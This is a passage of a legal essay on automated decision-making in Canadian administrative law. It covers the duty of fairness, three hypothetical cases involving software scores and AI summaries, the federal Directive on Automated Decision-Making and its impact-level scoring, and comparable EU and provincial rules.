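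That is more honest, but it would not meet the standard in *Vavilov* when someone stands to lose a home or their liberty, because admitting that there is no explanation does not justify the decision. Though Lang does not go this far, the argument seems to imply that for serious decisions, an agency could use an unexplained score to choose which files to investigate, but an official would then have to find grounds for the decision that do not depend on the score.

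An official might still approve a system's recommendations without thinking about them. Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, points out that the legal test for bias is whether a reasonable person would think the decision-maker able to act fairly, which does not require proof of actual bias. Scassa suggests that an official who "regularly and unreflexively accepts" a system's recommendations might fail this test. Scassa also doubts that agencies can deal with bias by statistical correction alone, and draws on *R. v. R.D.S.* (1997), in which judges disagreed about whether a Black judge's remarks about police and race showed bias.

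### A disability benefit and a fraud score

Suppose a province pays a woman with multiple sclerosis $1,400 a month. Software compares her bank records with those of past fraud cases and scores her 91 out of 100, and an officer stops the payments. The deposits that raised her score came from her brother, who was repaying a loan.

The officer has to find facts about one person, which favours a fairly strict procedure. If that person can appeal to a tribunal, she may be owed less procedure at the first stage, although an appeal is not much use if she loses her apartment while waiting. The importance of the decision strongly favours her. She may also have a legitimate expectation if the agency promises to contact people before it cuts them off. Because the agency handles thousands of files, it can reasonably prefer letters to interviews.

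Section 7 may not cover the loss of a benefit, so she would rely on the duty of fairness. Precedent entitles her to know the allegation and answer it. The argument that the agency must also disclose the score and the deposits behind it rests on an analogy to *Suresh*, where the minister had to disclose a staff memorandum because she had relied on it. This officer relied on the score in much the same way. But *Suresh* was a section 7 case about torture, and a court might accept a summary here.

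Her right to reasons has firmer support. *Baker* requires reasons for important decisions, and under *Vavilov* those reasons must address the loss of her livelihood. Courts enforce this requirement in benefits cases. *Federal Court quashes 'stream of consciousness' CERB decision* (Singh, 2026) reports that the court set aside a finding that someone was ineligible for a pandemic benefit because the reasons for the finding were "hardly" intelligible. "High fraud score" would be intelligible, but it would not explain why the officer thought she had undeclared income.

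The best argument for human review, by analogy with the right to be heard, is that an officer must read her explanation, preferably before the payments stop, and be free to continue or restore them. If the officer suspects that she and her brother invented the loan, her credibility is at issue and she has a decent claim to an interview, though the Supreme Court established that point for refugees, not for people on benefits.

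### A refugee claim and a generated summary

Next, suppose a member of the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB) hears a refugee claimant, reads a language model's summary of a 300-page file and refuses the claim. The summary leaves out a doctor's report on the claimant's scars. This should not happen at present, because the IRB's internal policies prohibit using AI to prepare and decide cases. The IRB noted this when it announced its rules for parties' use of AI, which took effect in September 2026.

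Almost every factor favours the claimant. The member acts much like a judge, and the claimant may face persecution. An appeal would count slightly against the claimant. The published ban might create a legitimate expectation that no member will use a model. The Board knows a great deal about running hearings, but not obviously about checking summaries.

Under *Singh*, the 1985 refugee case, the claimant is entitled to an oral hearing if credibility is in question. Reasons that ignored the doctor's report would probably fail under *Vavilov*, and the court would not need to know how the member came to overlook it.

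The argument for disclosing the summary itself depends on an analogy to *Suresh*, where the withheld memorandum contained arguments for a particular result. The Board could reply that a neutral summary adds nothing to a file the claimant already has. The claimant can answer that an omission can do as much damage as an argument, and that only someone who knows the file will notice it. *Baker* helps the claimant because it extended the duty of impartiality to the junior officer who summarised the file.

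Officials have long relied on summaries from their staff, and no rule requires them to read every page. But the claimant would also say that the member must read the important evidence itself, not just a summary of it. The analogy is strongest for evidence that could decide the claim, such as the doctor's report.

### A prisoner and a custody score

Finally, suppose a federal prison's software gives a prisoner 27 points, one above the limit for minimum security, and the warden moves him to medium security. Three of the points are for an escape attempt by another man with the same surname.

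The warden is predicting risk, which involves discretion and favours a looser procedure, as does the prison's experience in keeping order. In an emergency, the prison could reasonably move the prisoner before hearing him. But a stricter procedure is favoured because he loses much of his residual liberty (the freedom he still has inside the prison) and an internal grievance may be his only appeal. If the prison's manual tells wardens to consider reasons for departing from a score, he can also expect the warden to do so.

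Section 7 applies to the move, and *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005) is a very close precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court found several transfers to medium security unlawful because the prison service had withheld the scoring matrix for the computerised tool behind them. The Court relied on a disclosure duty in the federal corrections statute, so this prisoner can probably get the matrix and use it to find the error. A provincial prisoner whose statute contained no such duty would have to argue by analogy that section 7 requires the same disclosure.

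*Baker* and *Vavilov* support written reasons for a decision this serious, and those reasons should explain why this man needs stricter custody. The argument that the warden must personally consider lowering the score rests on an analogy, and the argument that section 7 would forbid the prison to let the software make the transfer alone rests on a weaker one. In all three cases, the person has good authority for disclosure or reasons, but has to derive a right to human review from rules made for other purposes.

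### Statutory authority to automate

An official generally cannot hand a statutory power to someone else unless the statute allows it, and the same rule should restrict handing it to software. Parliament has dealt with this for much of immigration law. Section 186.1(5) of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) lets the minister use "an electronic system, including an automated system" to make a decision, and lets an officer do the same if the minister has made the system available. Its opening words, "for greater certainty", suggest that Parliament thought the power already existed. The section does not mention members of the Immigration and Refugee Board, so the Board would need some other authority before it let software decide refugee claims.

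Parliament passed the provision in 2015 and the government brought it into force two years later. The explanatory note in the *Canada Gazette*, Vol. 151, No. 21 (2017), described it as "clear authority" for automated decisions and acknowledged "potential policy and legal concerns" about automation and advanced analytics. The Commons immigration committee had held one hearing on the changes, with four witnesses.

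This part of the Act contains nothing about disclosure, reasons or human review, so the duty of fairness should still apply. Daly likewise argues in an Administrative Law Matters post that when a statute authorises automation, it solves the problem of delegation, but all other legal requirements still apply.

Where a statute does not mention automation, a person might argue that a machine's output is not a decision. An Australian court accepted something like this in *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where the majority held that a computer-generated letter involved no "mental process of reaching a conclusion". But the argument could hurt the people it is supposed to help, because an agency could use it to disown a computer-generated approval.

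### Whether fundamental justice requires a human

No Canadian court appears to have held that section 7 requires a human decision-maker. Karas (2026) explains in *AI and accountability* that the Federal Court does ask whether an officer made the final decision when it reviews the immigration department's use of processing software. But in those cases the court applied the ordinary law of fairness and reasonableness, and an officer had signed the refusal.

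The closest ruling, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, concerns a private arbitration. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrator had rejected a clinic's claim for millions of dollars from a public health authority, in reasons full of invented legal sources. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Quebec's Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to another firm, Fasken, the court held that the arbitrator had improperly delegated authority by relying on AI in this way, but that minimal use of AI would not be enough to annul an award. The ruling helps anyone arguing for a human decision-maker, but arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, and a minister who gets hers from section 186.1(5) is in a stronger position to defend using AI.

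Some lawyers think existing law already requires human oversight of AI decisions. Escott (2025), in *Duty to give AI reasons*, calls this oversight the latest form of a long-standing duty, and would require the person overseeing a tool to understand and explain its analysis. Escott relies heavily on guidelines that courts have adopted for their own use of AI. These guidelines are evidence that judges like the principle, but they do not bind a benefits agency or a prison.

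The right to be heard is the most natural place to look for a constitutional rule, and it clearly excludes some systems. A fraud model with fixed inputs cannot take in a letter from the woman's brother, so it cannot hear her in any useful sense. A language model can process the letter and reply to it. Judges usually decide whether an official considered an argument by reading the reasons, and a model can produce reasons that respond to every point. Lang's objection to contrived explanations matters here, because those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But that is an argument for reasons that reflect how the decision was made, and it would apply equally to a dishonest official.

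Another possible source is the rule that whoever hears a case must decide it. Sancho McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), draws on cases about tribunals whose members meet to discuss a pending decision. The courts allow these meetings for consistency, but a tribunal may not force the members hearing the case to attend. The discussion must stick to law and policy, and those members must remain free to decide for themselves. McCann would apply the same limits to software, so an agency should not make officials use a tool unless the legislature has directed it. It also should not set quotas that officials could meet only by using one.

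This rule works well against an arrangement in which an official hears the person but a score effectively determines the result. It works less well against full automation, where one system receives all the evidence and decides without interference. Taken alone, the rule would restrict a prison that gives its warden a score more than a prison that removes the warden from the process, which is an odd result for an argument about the importance of humans.

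McCann's argument about fettering is stronger. Fettering happens when an official who has discretion treats a rule or guideline as binding and stops considering the individual case. McCann argues that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion, because its designers have fixed the limits of its possible answers in advance. On this view, software can issue Vancouver's dog licences, because anyone who supplies the information and pays the fee gets one, but it should not decide whether a particular dog is likely to attack without provocation. An official may consult software about the dog but must still form their own opinion.

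The description fits a scoring model better than a language model, which can respond to facts nobody anticipated. The larger problem is that the rule against fettering protects discretion granted by a legislature, and the legislature can take that discretion away. Section 7 would then help only indirectly. McCann notes that an automated system might deprive people of liberty in an arbitrary or overbroad way, for instance by catching people the law had no reason to catch. A court could respond by requiring some way to make exceptions, but a human would not have to make them.

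Impartiality supports a similar conclusion. Scassa's argument applies to an official who always agrees with the machine. For a machine acting alone, the nearest rule is the duty to keep an open mind, which McCann explains as a test of whether making submissions would be futile. A custody score that stays at 27 whatever the prisoner writes would fail that test. A system that corrected the mistaken escape record when he pointed it out might pass, and personal hostility toward him would not affect its decision.

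Together these rules require a decision-maker that can take in what a person says, change the result and give the true grounds for it. In many agencies only a human can do all three today, so a court could order human review without announcing a new principle. But the order would depend on the limits of current software, and an agency with a better system could later ask a court to lift it. The exception is long detention of the kind in *Charkaoui*, where fundamental justice requires an independent and impartial judge, and the court plainly meant a person.

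Advocates of a permanent rule would need a new principle of fundamental justice. Section 186.1(5) weakens their case, because Parliament is unlikely to have authorised automated decisions if there were already a consensus that only humans may decide. They would also have to define a human decision precisely enough that a single click would not count as one. A narrower principle would have a better chance, for example that nobody should lose their liberty until a person with the power to prevent it has considered their case.

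### Courts act late and only for people who sue

The man in *Horvath* lost his refugee status in 2024. He won in November 2026, but what he got was another decision by the same division of the Board. The woman with the fraud score could not wait that long for money to pay her rent, and she might never find a lawyer.

Even people who sue may have little success. Daly noted in 2023 that judges normally work from the material that was before the official, which is unlikely to include how the software sorted the file. They also rarely review an agency's choice of whom to investigate. Karas adds that applicants must show how a tool affected their case, often without the information to do so. The women in *Barre* had to guess that the government had used facial recognition.

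In *Fair Process*, a thesis on automation in the immigration department, Tao (2025) concludes that courts struggle to review automated decisions because outsiders do not understand how they were made. Tao wants Parliament to write procedural protections into the immigration statute so that the department gets decisions right the first time. Tao also calls the use of the Baker factors for automated systems under-explored, so anyone who relies on them is depending on law that judges have not yet made.

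Case-by-case review need not delay protection, because the duty of fairness binds an agency from its first decision, and a sensible agency will not wait for a judge to enforce it. One ruling can also change a procedure for everyone, as when Parliament responded to *Charkaoui* by creating special advocates. And judges can see what went wrong in an actual case, which a legislature writing detailed rules in advance has to guess.

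But *Charkaoui* concerned secret evidence, a defect that any lawyer could find by reading the statute. Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags one honest recipient in ten. Each of these recipients gets a letter about their own bank deposits and has no way to know that others were wrongly flagged too. Most will not sue. If one does, she may well win because the officer's reasons were inadequate, and the agency can then write better letters and continue using the same model.

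## The case for fixing the safeguards in advance

Someone who sues over a bad fraud score may get a better letter from the agency, but she will rarely get the agency to test the model. A government that sets safeguards before the software runs does not have to wait for a lawsuit. Canada's federal government has tried this since 2019 through the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat works for the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how departments are run.

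The sliding scale comes from the courts. The Directive's 2023 text defines procedural fairness as a requirement that grows or shrinks with a decision's significance and its "impact on rights and interests". Under the Directive, a department rather than a court applies the scale, and does so in advance. It works out the stakes once for the whole system, then looks up the safeguards in a table.

Fixing the safeguards in advance benefits people without their having to do anything. The Directive requires a department to have processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias before launch, and for monitoring the results afterwards. If a federal department had built the model that wrongly flags one honest recipient in ten, a decent test could have caught the problem before anyone received a letter. Officials also benefit because they can read which safeguards they must provide instead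 of guessing how a judge will weigh the five Baker factors.

### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive applies when a federal department uses a system to make or assist an administrative decision about a client. A client can be a business, a federal employee or a foreigner abroad. The Directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope. It also covers pilot projects whose output affects real people, but not laboratory tests on sample data.

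The department must also have developed or bought the system after April 1, 2020. The Directive covers an older system only if the department significantly modifies it, for instance by using it on a new group of clients. Routine retraining does not usually count. The prison service was already using the scoring tool in *May v. Ferndale* when the Supreme Court decided that case in 2005, so the Directive would not apply to that tool unless the service has significantly modified it since 2020.

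### What each impact level requires

Once a department knows the Directive applies, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department manages that risk. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes some of the wording. Departments must state, for example, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether they can reverse the effects of a decision, and how long those effects could last. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the final result.

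The score puts the system at one of four impact levels. In the 2023 text, Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are usually brief and reversible, and Level IV covers decisions with very high impact, whose effects are often irreversible and perpetual. The table lists the main requirements in that text.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
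| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | Same as II, plus published documentation on how the system works | Same as III |
| Explanation | Published explanation of common results | Explanation to each client with a refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, or specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | At least two qualified experts, or specifications in a journal | Same as III |
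| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Humans intervene at specific points and make the final decision | Same as III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top public servant | Treasury Board |

Other duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If the department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it, including for a court case.

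The line between Level II and Level III matters most for human review. At Level II and below, software may refuse an application with no official involved. At Level III and above, a human must make the final decision. The table does not specify how long that person should spend on the file or which documents they should read, so an official with forty files to clear in a morning could meet the requirement.

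### The fourth review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat must review the Directive every two years and began the fourth review in 2024. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring a notice even for Level I systems and a senior official's approval for systems at Levels I and II. Systems at those levels could still make decisions without human involvement, but staff would receive alerts about undesirable outputs and could override the decisions. At the higher levels, a refused client would learn how officers had used the system's output. The Secretariat also proposed banning some uses of AI.

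The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use those records to fix the system. This would be among the more useful changes, since it would let a department notice when its officers keep correcting the same mistake. Some proposals would instead remove duties, such as the requirement that departments release the source code they own.

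The government has adopted at least part of this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page for public servants, scheduled publication for late spring 2025. The questionnaire's October 2025 instructions cite a duty to approve updated assessments and a second reporting duty, both of which match the proposals and were absent from the 2023 text. The instructions confirm that human involvement still increases with the impact level. Some of the subsection numbers they cite fit neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft, which suggests that the government revised the draft before adopting it. The instructions do not mention notice at Level I or the power to override, so it is safer to treat those two as proposals.

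### How the score works

A system can score up to 169 points for risk, which the Secretariat calls the raw impact score. Up to 55 points come from the data it uses, 52 from its impact, 22 from the project, 17 from the system itself, 15 from the algorithm and 8 from the type of decision. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

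The department also earns up to 75 points for mitigation, meaning its efforts to manage the risks. It deducts 15% from the raw score only if it earns at least 60 of those points (80%).

| Hypothetical system | Final score | Share of 169 | Level | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for impact and type of decision, none elsewhere | 60 | 36% | II | No |
| No marks for impact or type of decision, full marks elsewhere | 109 | 64% | III | Yes |
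| Raw score of 95, mitigation below 60 | 95 | 56% | III | Yes |
| Raw score of 95, mitigation of 60 or more | about 81 | 48% | II | No |

The first row is a serious problem for anyone who regards the Directive as a written version of the courts' scale. A decision could permanently have the worst possible effect on someone's rights, health and income, and the software could still make it alone, even though such a decision fits the Directive's own description of Level IV. Even among the 52 points for impact, some measure effects on staff and the environment rather than what the person stands to lose.

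No real system will score exactly like this, because software that decides about someone's liberty will use personal information, which raises the score. It needs only about 26 more points to reach Level III, but a simple tool may not get them. The prison points sheet that moved a man to medium security because another prisoner with the same surname had tried to escape is an example. A sheet like that can be easy to explain, made in-house and incapable of learning, all of which should keep its score down. Scoring simple software lower makes some sense, since it is easier to check. But the prison mixed up two men's records, and it could have made that mistake with any software.

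The second row shows the opposite problem. A complicated system that draws on sensitive data from many sources can reach Level III even if it scores no points for its effect on people. This case is even less realistic than the first, and the error would lead only to some unnecessary caution.

The deduction for mitigation is harder to defend, because it can remove safeguards even though the person affected stands to lose just as much. When a department earns the deduction, raw scores from about 86 to 100 fall from Level III to Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision, a second expert or its deputy head's approval.

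The best defence of the discount is that mitigation makes mistakes less likely. The questions cover data quality, audit trails, the reasons a system produces, recourse and privacy, and a well-tested system with a good appeal process probably needs less supervision. But the discount does not depend on which of these a department has done. A department could reach 60 points without consulting anyone, since consultation is worth only 10 of the 75. Good privacy paperwork also counts towards the 60, although it would not help an applicant whose medical report the software overlooked. It would be better for mitigation to reduce the approvals a department needs, and for the raw score to determine whether a human decides.

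A department that does not know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows little about a vendor's model can therefore get a lower impact level than one that has investigated it. Completing the questionnaire a second time should resolve many of these gaps, but on launch day a department may know no more about how a vendor trained its model than it did a year earlier. The highest score would be a better default because it would give the department a reason to find out.

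### Two immigration tools and two employment insurance tools

In November 2025 the immigration department published its assessment of software for study permit extensions. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw score of 58, a mitigation score of 69 and Level II. The raw score is about 34% of the October 2025 maximum. The discount would lower that to 29%, which is still Level II.

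The software can approve a student's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision, so the department provides more human involvement than Level II requires. Yet this fairly cautious tool scored only two points lower than the hypothetical system that does maximum and permanent harm to people. A scale based on what people stand to lose should put the two much further apart.

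The department also treated the effects of a refusal as reversible, partly because a refused student has 90 days to reapply or can go to the Federal Court for judicial review. That assessment seems generous. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court thought that the lack of an appeal called for more procedure, even though Mavis Baker could ask for judicial review. A student who wins in court a year later may also have lost a year of study.

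An older assessment from the same department (IRCC, 2023) gives a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 to a tool that automates part of its workflow. The mitigation score did not lower the raw score, and the tool was also at Level II.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the Secretariat keeps revising the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, noted that the scoring had changed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that organises employment insurance work show 30 points and Level I, while those for a tool meant to reduce a backlog of employment insurance claims show 27 points and Level II. The lower score got the higher level, probably because the two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire.

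Because the first tool was at Level I, it needed no peer review or notice. Officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, which is a sensible safeguard, but claimants who aren't told that software affects the order of the work have less reason to ask.

### One level for everyone

A judge applying the Baker factors considers what the decision means for the person in court, whereas an impact level covers everyone the system deals with. For most students, a refused extension means a disrupted degree, but for a few it could mean returning to a country where they are in danger. The questionnaire prompts departments to identify groups that the system could hurt most and groups it should not deal with at all, but it cannot pick out a student in danger whose form looks like everyone else's.

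Supporters can reply that the Directive sets a minimum and leaves the courts free to require more. Its duty to explain refusals applies "in addition to any applicable legal requirement", so a Level II system that affects someone's liberty must still satisfy section 7. This is a good answer as long as officials remember those other requirements. But a department may treat the requirements for its system's level as all it owes, and the student would then have to rely on a lawsuit again.

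### Departments grade their own systems

The department that wants the software also answers the questions about it. That gives it an interest in a low score, particularly near the line between Levels II and III. It can lower the score without lying, because much of the questionnaire calls for judgment. Honest people can disagree about whether an effect on someone's income is "moderate" or "high", and a manager with a backlog will tend to choose "moderate".

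Publication is one check on this. The Open Government Portal lists assessments for passport facial recognition, work permits and emergency travel for Ukrainians, and anyone can read and dispute the answers. However, according to IRCC's 2023 assessment, the department may keep the tool's rules from the public to protect the immigration system. Outsiders would then struggle to judge whether the answers about those rules are right.

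Peer review is another check, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only for systems at Level II or above. A department that wrongly rates its system at Level I therefore does not have to consult the experts who might have noticed the error. The fourth review proposed that peer reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system, which would help with systems rated Level II that belong at Level III, but not with those wrongly rated Level I.

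The review also proposed that the official responsible for the program approve the assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the Directive. This would identify who is responsible for a bad answer, but that official still runs the program that stands to benefit from the software. An independent body could do more by regrading a random sample of systems each year, including some at Level I. That should be inexpensive, and departments would not know in advance which of their answers would be checked.

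### The missing institutions

The Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's statute excludes it. It does not apply to national security systems or the Canadian Armed Forces either, although it covers the Department of National Defence. It also does not bind the provinces, so it would not help the woman who lost her provincial disability benefit.

These gaps are large, and they mean the written scale leaves out some of the people who have the most to lose. The revenue agency has power over people's benefits as well as their taxes, and *Suresh* and *Charkaoui*, in which the courts gave some of the strongest protections, were national security cases.

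The government replies that these bodies can follow the Directive anyway. An agency can agree with the Treasury Board to adopt it, and the scope guide tells departments with national security systems to meet every requirement that would not harm security. The guide adds that a department can sometimes publish an assessment of such a system without revealing anything sensitive. If so, it is hard to see why the assessment should be optional. The government could require it by default and make the department justify each omission, much as *Charkaoui* made ministers justify secrecy.

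Departments covered by the Directive can also ask a federal review board for exceptions, after two of their own senior officials have approved the request. The people affected have no part in this process.

### Whether a person can enforce the Directive

The Directive is government policy, not a statute. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach and can use any measure that federal financial administration law allows. A department that ignores the Directive therefore answers to other officials, and nothing in the text lets a refused applicant sue because she received no notice.

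Her best argument is legitimate expectations, the Baker factor that can hold an agency to the procedure it has promised. *Agraira v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2013) is a helpful precedent. A Libyan man had asked a minister to lift a finding that barred him from Canada on security grounds, and the government had published guidelines on how it handled such requests. The Supreme Court held that he could expect the minister to follow the guidelines because they were public and amounted to a fairly complete procedural code. He still lost, because he had not shown that the minister departed from them.

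The promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. Parts of the Directive seem to pass that test, because the requirements to explain a refusal and to have a human make the final decision at Level III are each either met or not. The published assessment strengthens the argument by tying a particular system to a particular level. The applicant does not need to have relied on the promise, which matters because few applicants read Treasury Board directives before applying for a permit.

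The government would answer that the Directive instructs senior officials, whereas the guidelines in *Agraira* described how the government would handle one kind of application. It could also point to vague passages, such as the duty to allow human intervention "when appropriate". These points have some force, but a court could still enforce the precise duties and not the vague ones. The remedy would be procedural, so she would get the explanation or the human decision but might be refused again.

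She would have much more trouble if the department had put the system at the wrong level. Suppose it gave itself a mitigation score of 61 when an honest score was 55, which moved the system from Level III to Level II. The department would have kept every promise that comes with Level II, so she would have to challenge the questionnaire itself. A judge might say that scoring a system is more like making general policy, which the duty of fairness does not cover, than deciding her case. Even if the judge let her continue, she would be arguing about audit trails and data quality that only the department had examined.

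The government can also weaken the Directive at any time. Legitimate expectations may protect someone already in the process, but they do not stop a department from announcing a different process for next year's applicants.

The Directive could still help a future applicant in court, even if she never relies on it directly. The scope guide lists facial recognition that flags people for extra scrutiny among the systems covered, so a notice like the one required at Level II could spare her some of the guessing that the women in *Barre* had to do.

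### Putting the safeguards in a statute

Tao proposed in 2025 that Parliament write procedural protections into the immigration statute, which would solve the problem of enforcement. It is a little strange that section 186.1(5) gives the power to automate the force of law while the safeguards are only policy.

A statutory right to notice, an explanation or a human decision would apply whatever score the department gave its software, unless Parliament tied the right to the score. An applicant could rely on the right in the Federal Court without proving that it had been promised. It would also fit Tao's aim of getting decisions right the first time, because a department that expects to lose in court without the safeguards has a reason to build them before launch. Tao's proposal is limited to immigration, but much of the automation the federal government has made public is in that field.

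The main risk is that Parliament would write a weak list of safeguards. Under *Ocean Port*, a clear statute displaces the common-law duty of fairness. If the immigration statute promised a notice and a general explanation, the department could argue that Parliament had decided this was enough, and someone who now has a right to fuller reasons under *Baker* might end up worse off. To prevent this, the proposal should include a sentence stating that the new protections add to the duty of fairness.

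Statutes are also slow to change, and the Secretariat has already revised its questionnaire several times. Legislators could sensibly put the rights in the statute and leave the scoring to regulations.

Ontario has chosen a division of this kind but put very little in the statute. Its *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* (2024) covers provincial bodies, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies. The AI provisions set out duties to tell the public about the use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks and, in some circumstances, have a person oversee the system. Regulations determine which bodies and uses these duties cover and what they involve. Ontario brought the cybersecurity parts of the Act into force in January 2025 but left the AI provisions for later.

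The Act is stronger than the federal Directive in one way, because a future government would need the legislature's approval to repeal it. But it has no impact levels, and the Act itself does not entitle people to an explanation of their own results. The woman whose disability benefit stopped would learn that her province uses AI, and perhaps that somebody oversees it. Regulations would determine whether she could make that person look at her brother's loan, and cabinet can write or change them without a vote in the legislature.

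Quebec's public-sector privacy law gives people more ways to challenge a decision. Since 2023, a person subject to a decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information can ask for the reasons and main factors behind it, and can present their case to a staff member who can review the decision. But because these rights apply only to exclusively automated decisions, an agency can avoid them by having an official approve each result.

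Parliament has not come close to adopting either province's approach for federal departments. The proposed *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, which died in January 2025, would have regulated businesses but exempted federal government institutions.

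## The case for a right to a human whatever the stakes

The federal Directive guarantees a person a human decision only if the department has rated its system Level III or IV. Under the courts' scale, a judge decides afterward how much procedural protection the person's loss warranted. Some people argue that certain protections should not depend on anyone's estimate of the stakes.

There is good reason to distrust an agency's estimates of the stakes. The agency knows roughly how much a refusal harms most applicants, but only the particular applicant knows how much it would harm them. If everyone can ask for a human, the people with the most to lose can identify themselves by asking, and nobody has to rate the stakes of each decision in advance. A fixed right also stops an agency that is short of money from limiting human review by arguing that some group had little at stake.

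The view takes two forms. One gives everyone affected by a significant automated decision the same minimum rights, usually an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision. The other requires people to make certain decisions, however good the software is.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The best-known common minimum is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018 to companies as well as governments. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

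An organisation can automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute, and the EU's highest court has held that the statute must provide the same protections. So despite its wording, Article 22 mostly gives people a way to reach a human after the software has decided.

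### When a score counts as a decision

A lender can say that software only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

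The EU court held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The EU court also saw that a narrower reading would leave the woman unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

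The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which organisations can breach even if nobody complains. This should help people who would never think to object, since a regulator can act against the system itself.

A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how much the score influenced the bank. The same score might not count as a decision if a lender used it as one consideration among many. That distinction is sensible, but a borrower cannot easily find out how her lender uses the score.

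### An explanation for a ten-euro contract

The next important ruling concerned a much smaller loss. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another court then asked what the firm had to do to comply.

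According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary of the ruling, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It might do this by explaining how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one fewer late payment. Sending the customer the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could learn from it why they failed.

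If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved. How much a customer sees therefore still depends on weighing interests, but the regulator or court now does this instead of the firm.

If a government had made this decision, a Canadian judge applying the Baker factors would probably have put it near the bottom of the scale and might not have required reasons. The European customer did not have to show that a phone contract mattered as much as a home, but the GDPR also does not promise a fuller explanation to someone who loses a home.

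### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum claims or visas. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts.

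Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it does not set a fixed standard. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for some police and border uses. Article 14 also does not give the person affected any right to ask for a review.

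Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation, but not to have anyone reconsider the case. Someone significantly affected by a decision, who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an official sign each refusal. This fills the largest gap in Article 22.

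The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits and migration were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to delay them until December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval of the changes on 16 June, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, planned to approve them on 29 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, also lists new dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they are using a high-risk system on them. Article 86 applies only to systems that the delayed rules classify as high-risk, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

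### Reforms in the EU and the United Kingdom

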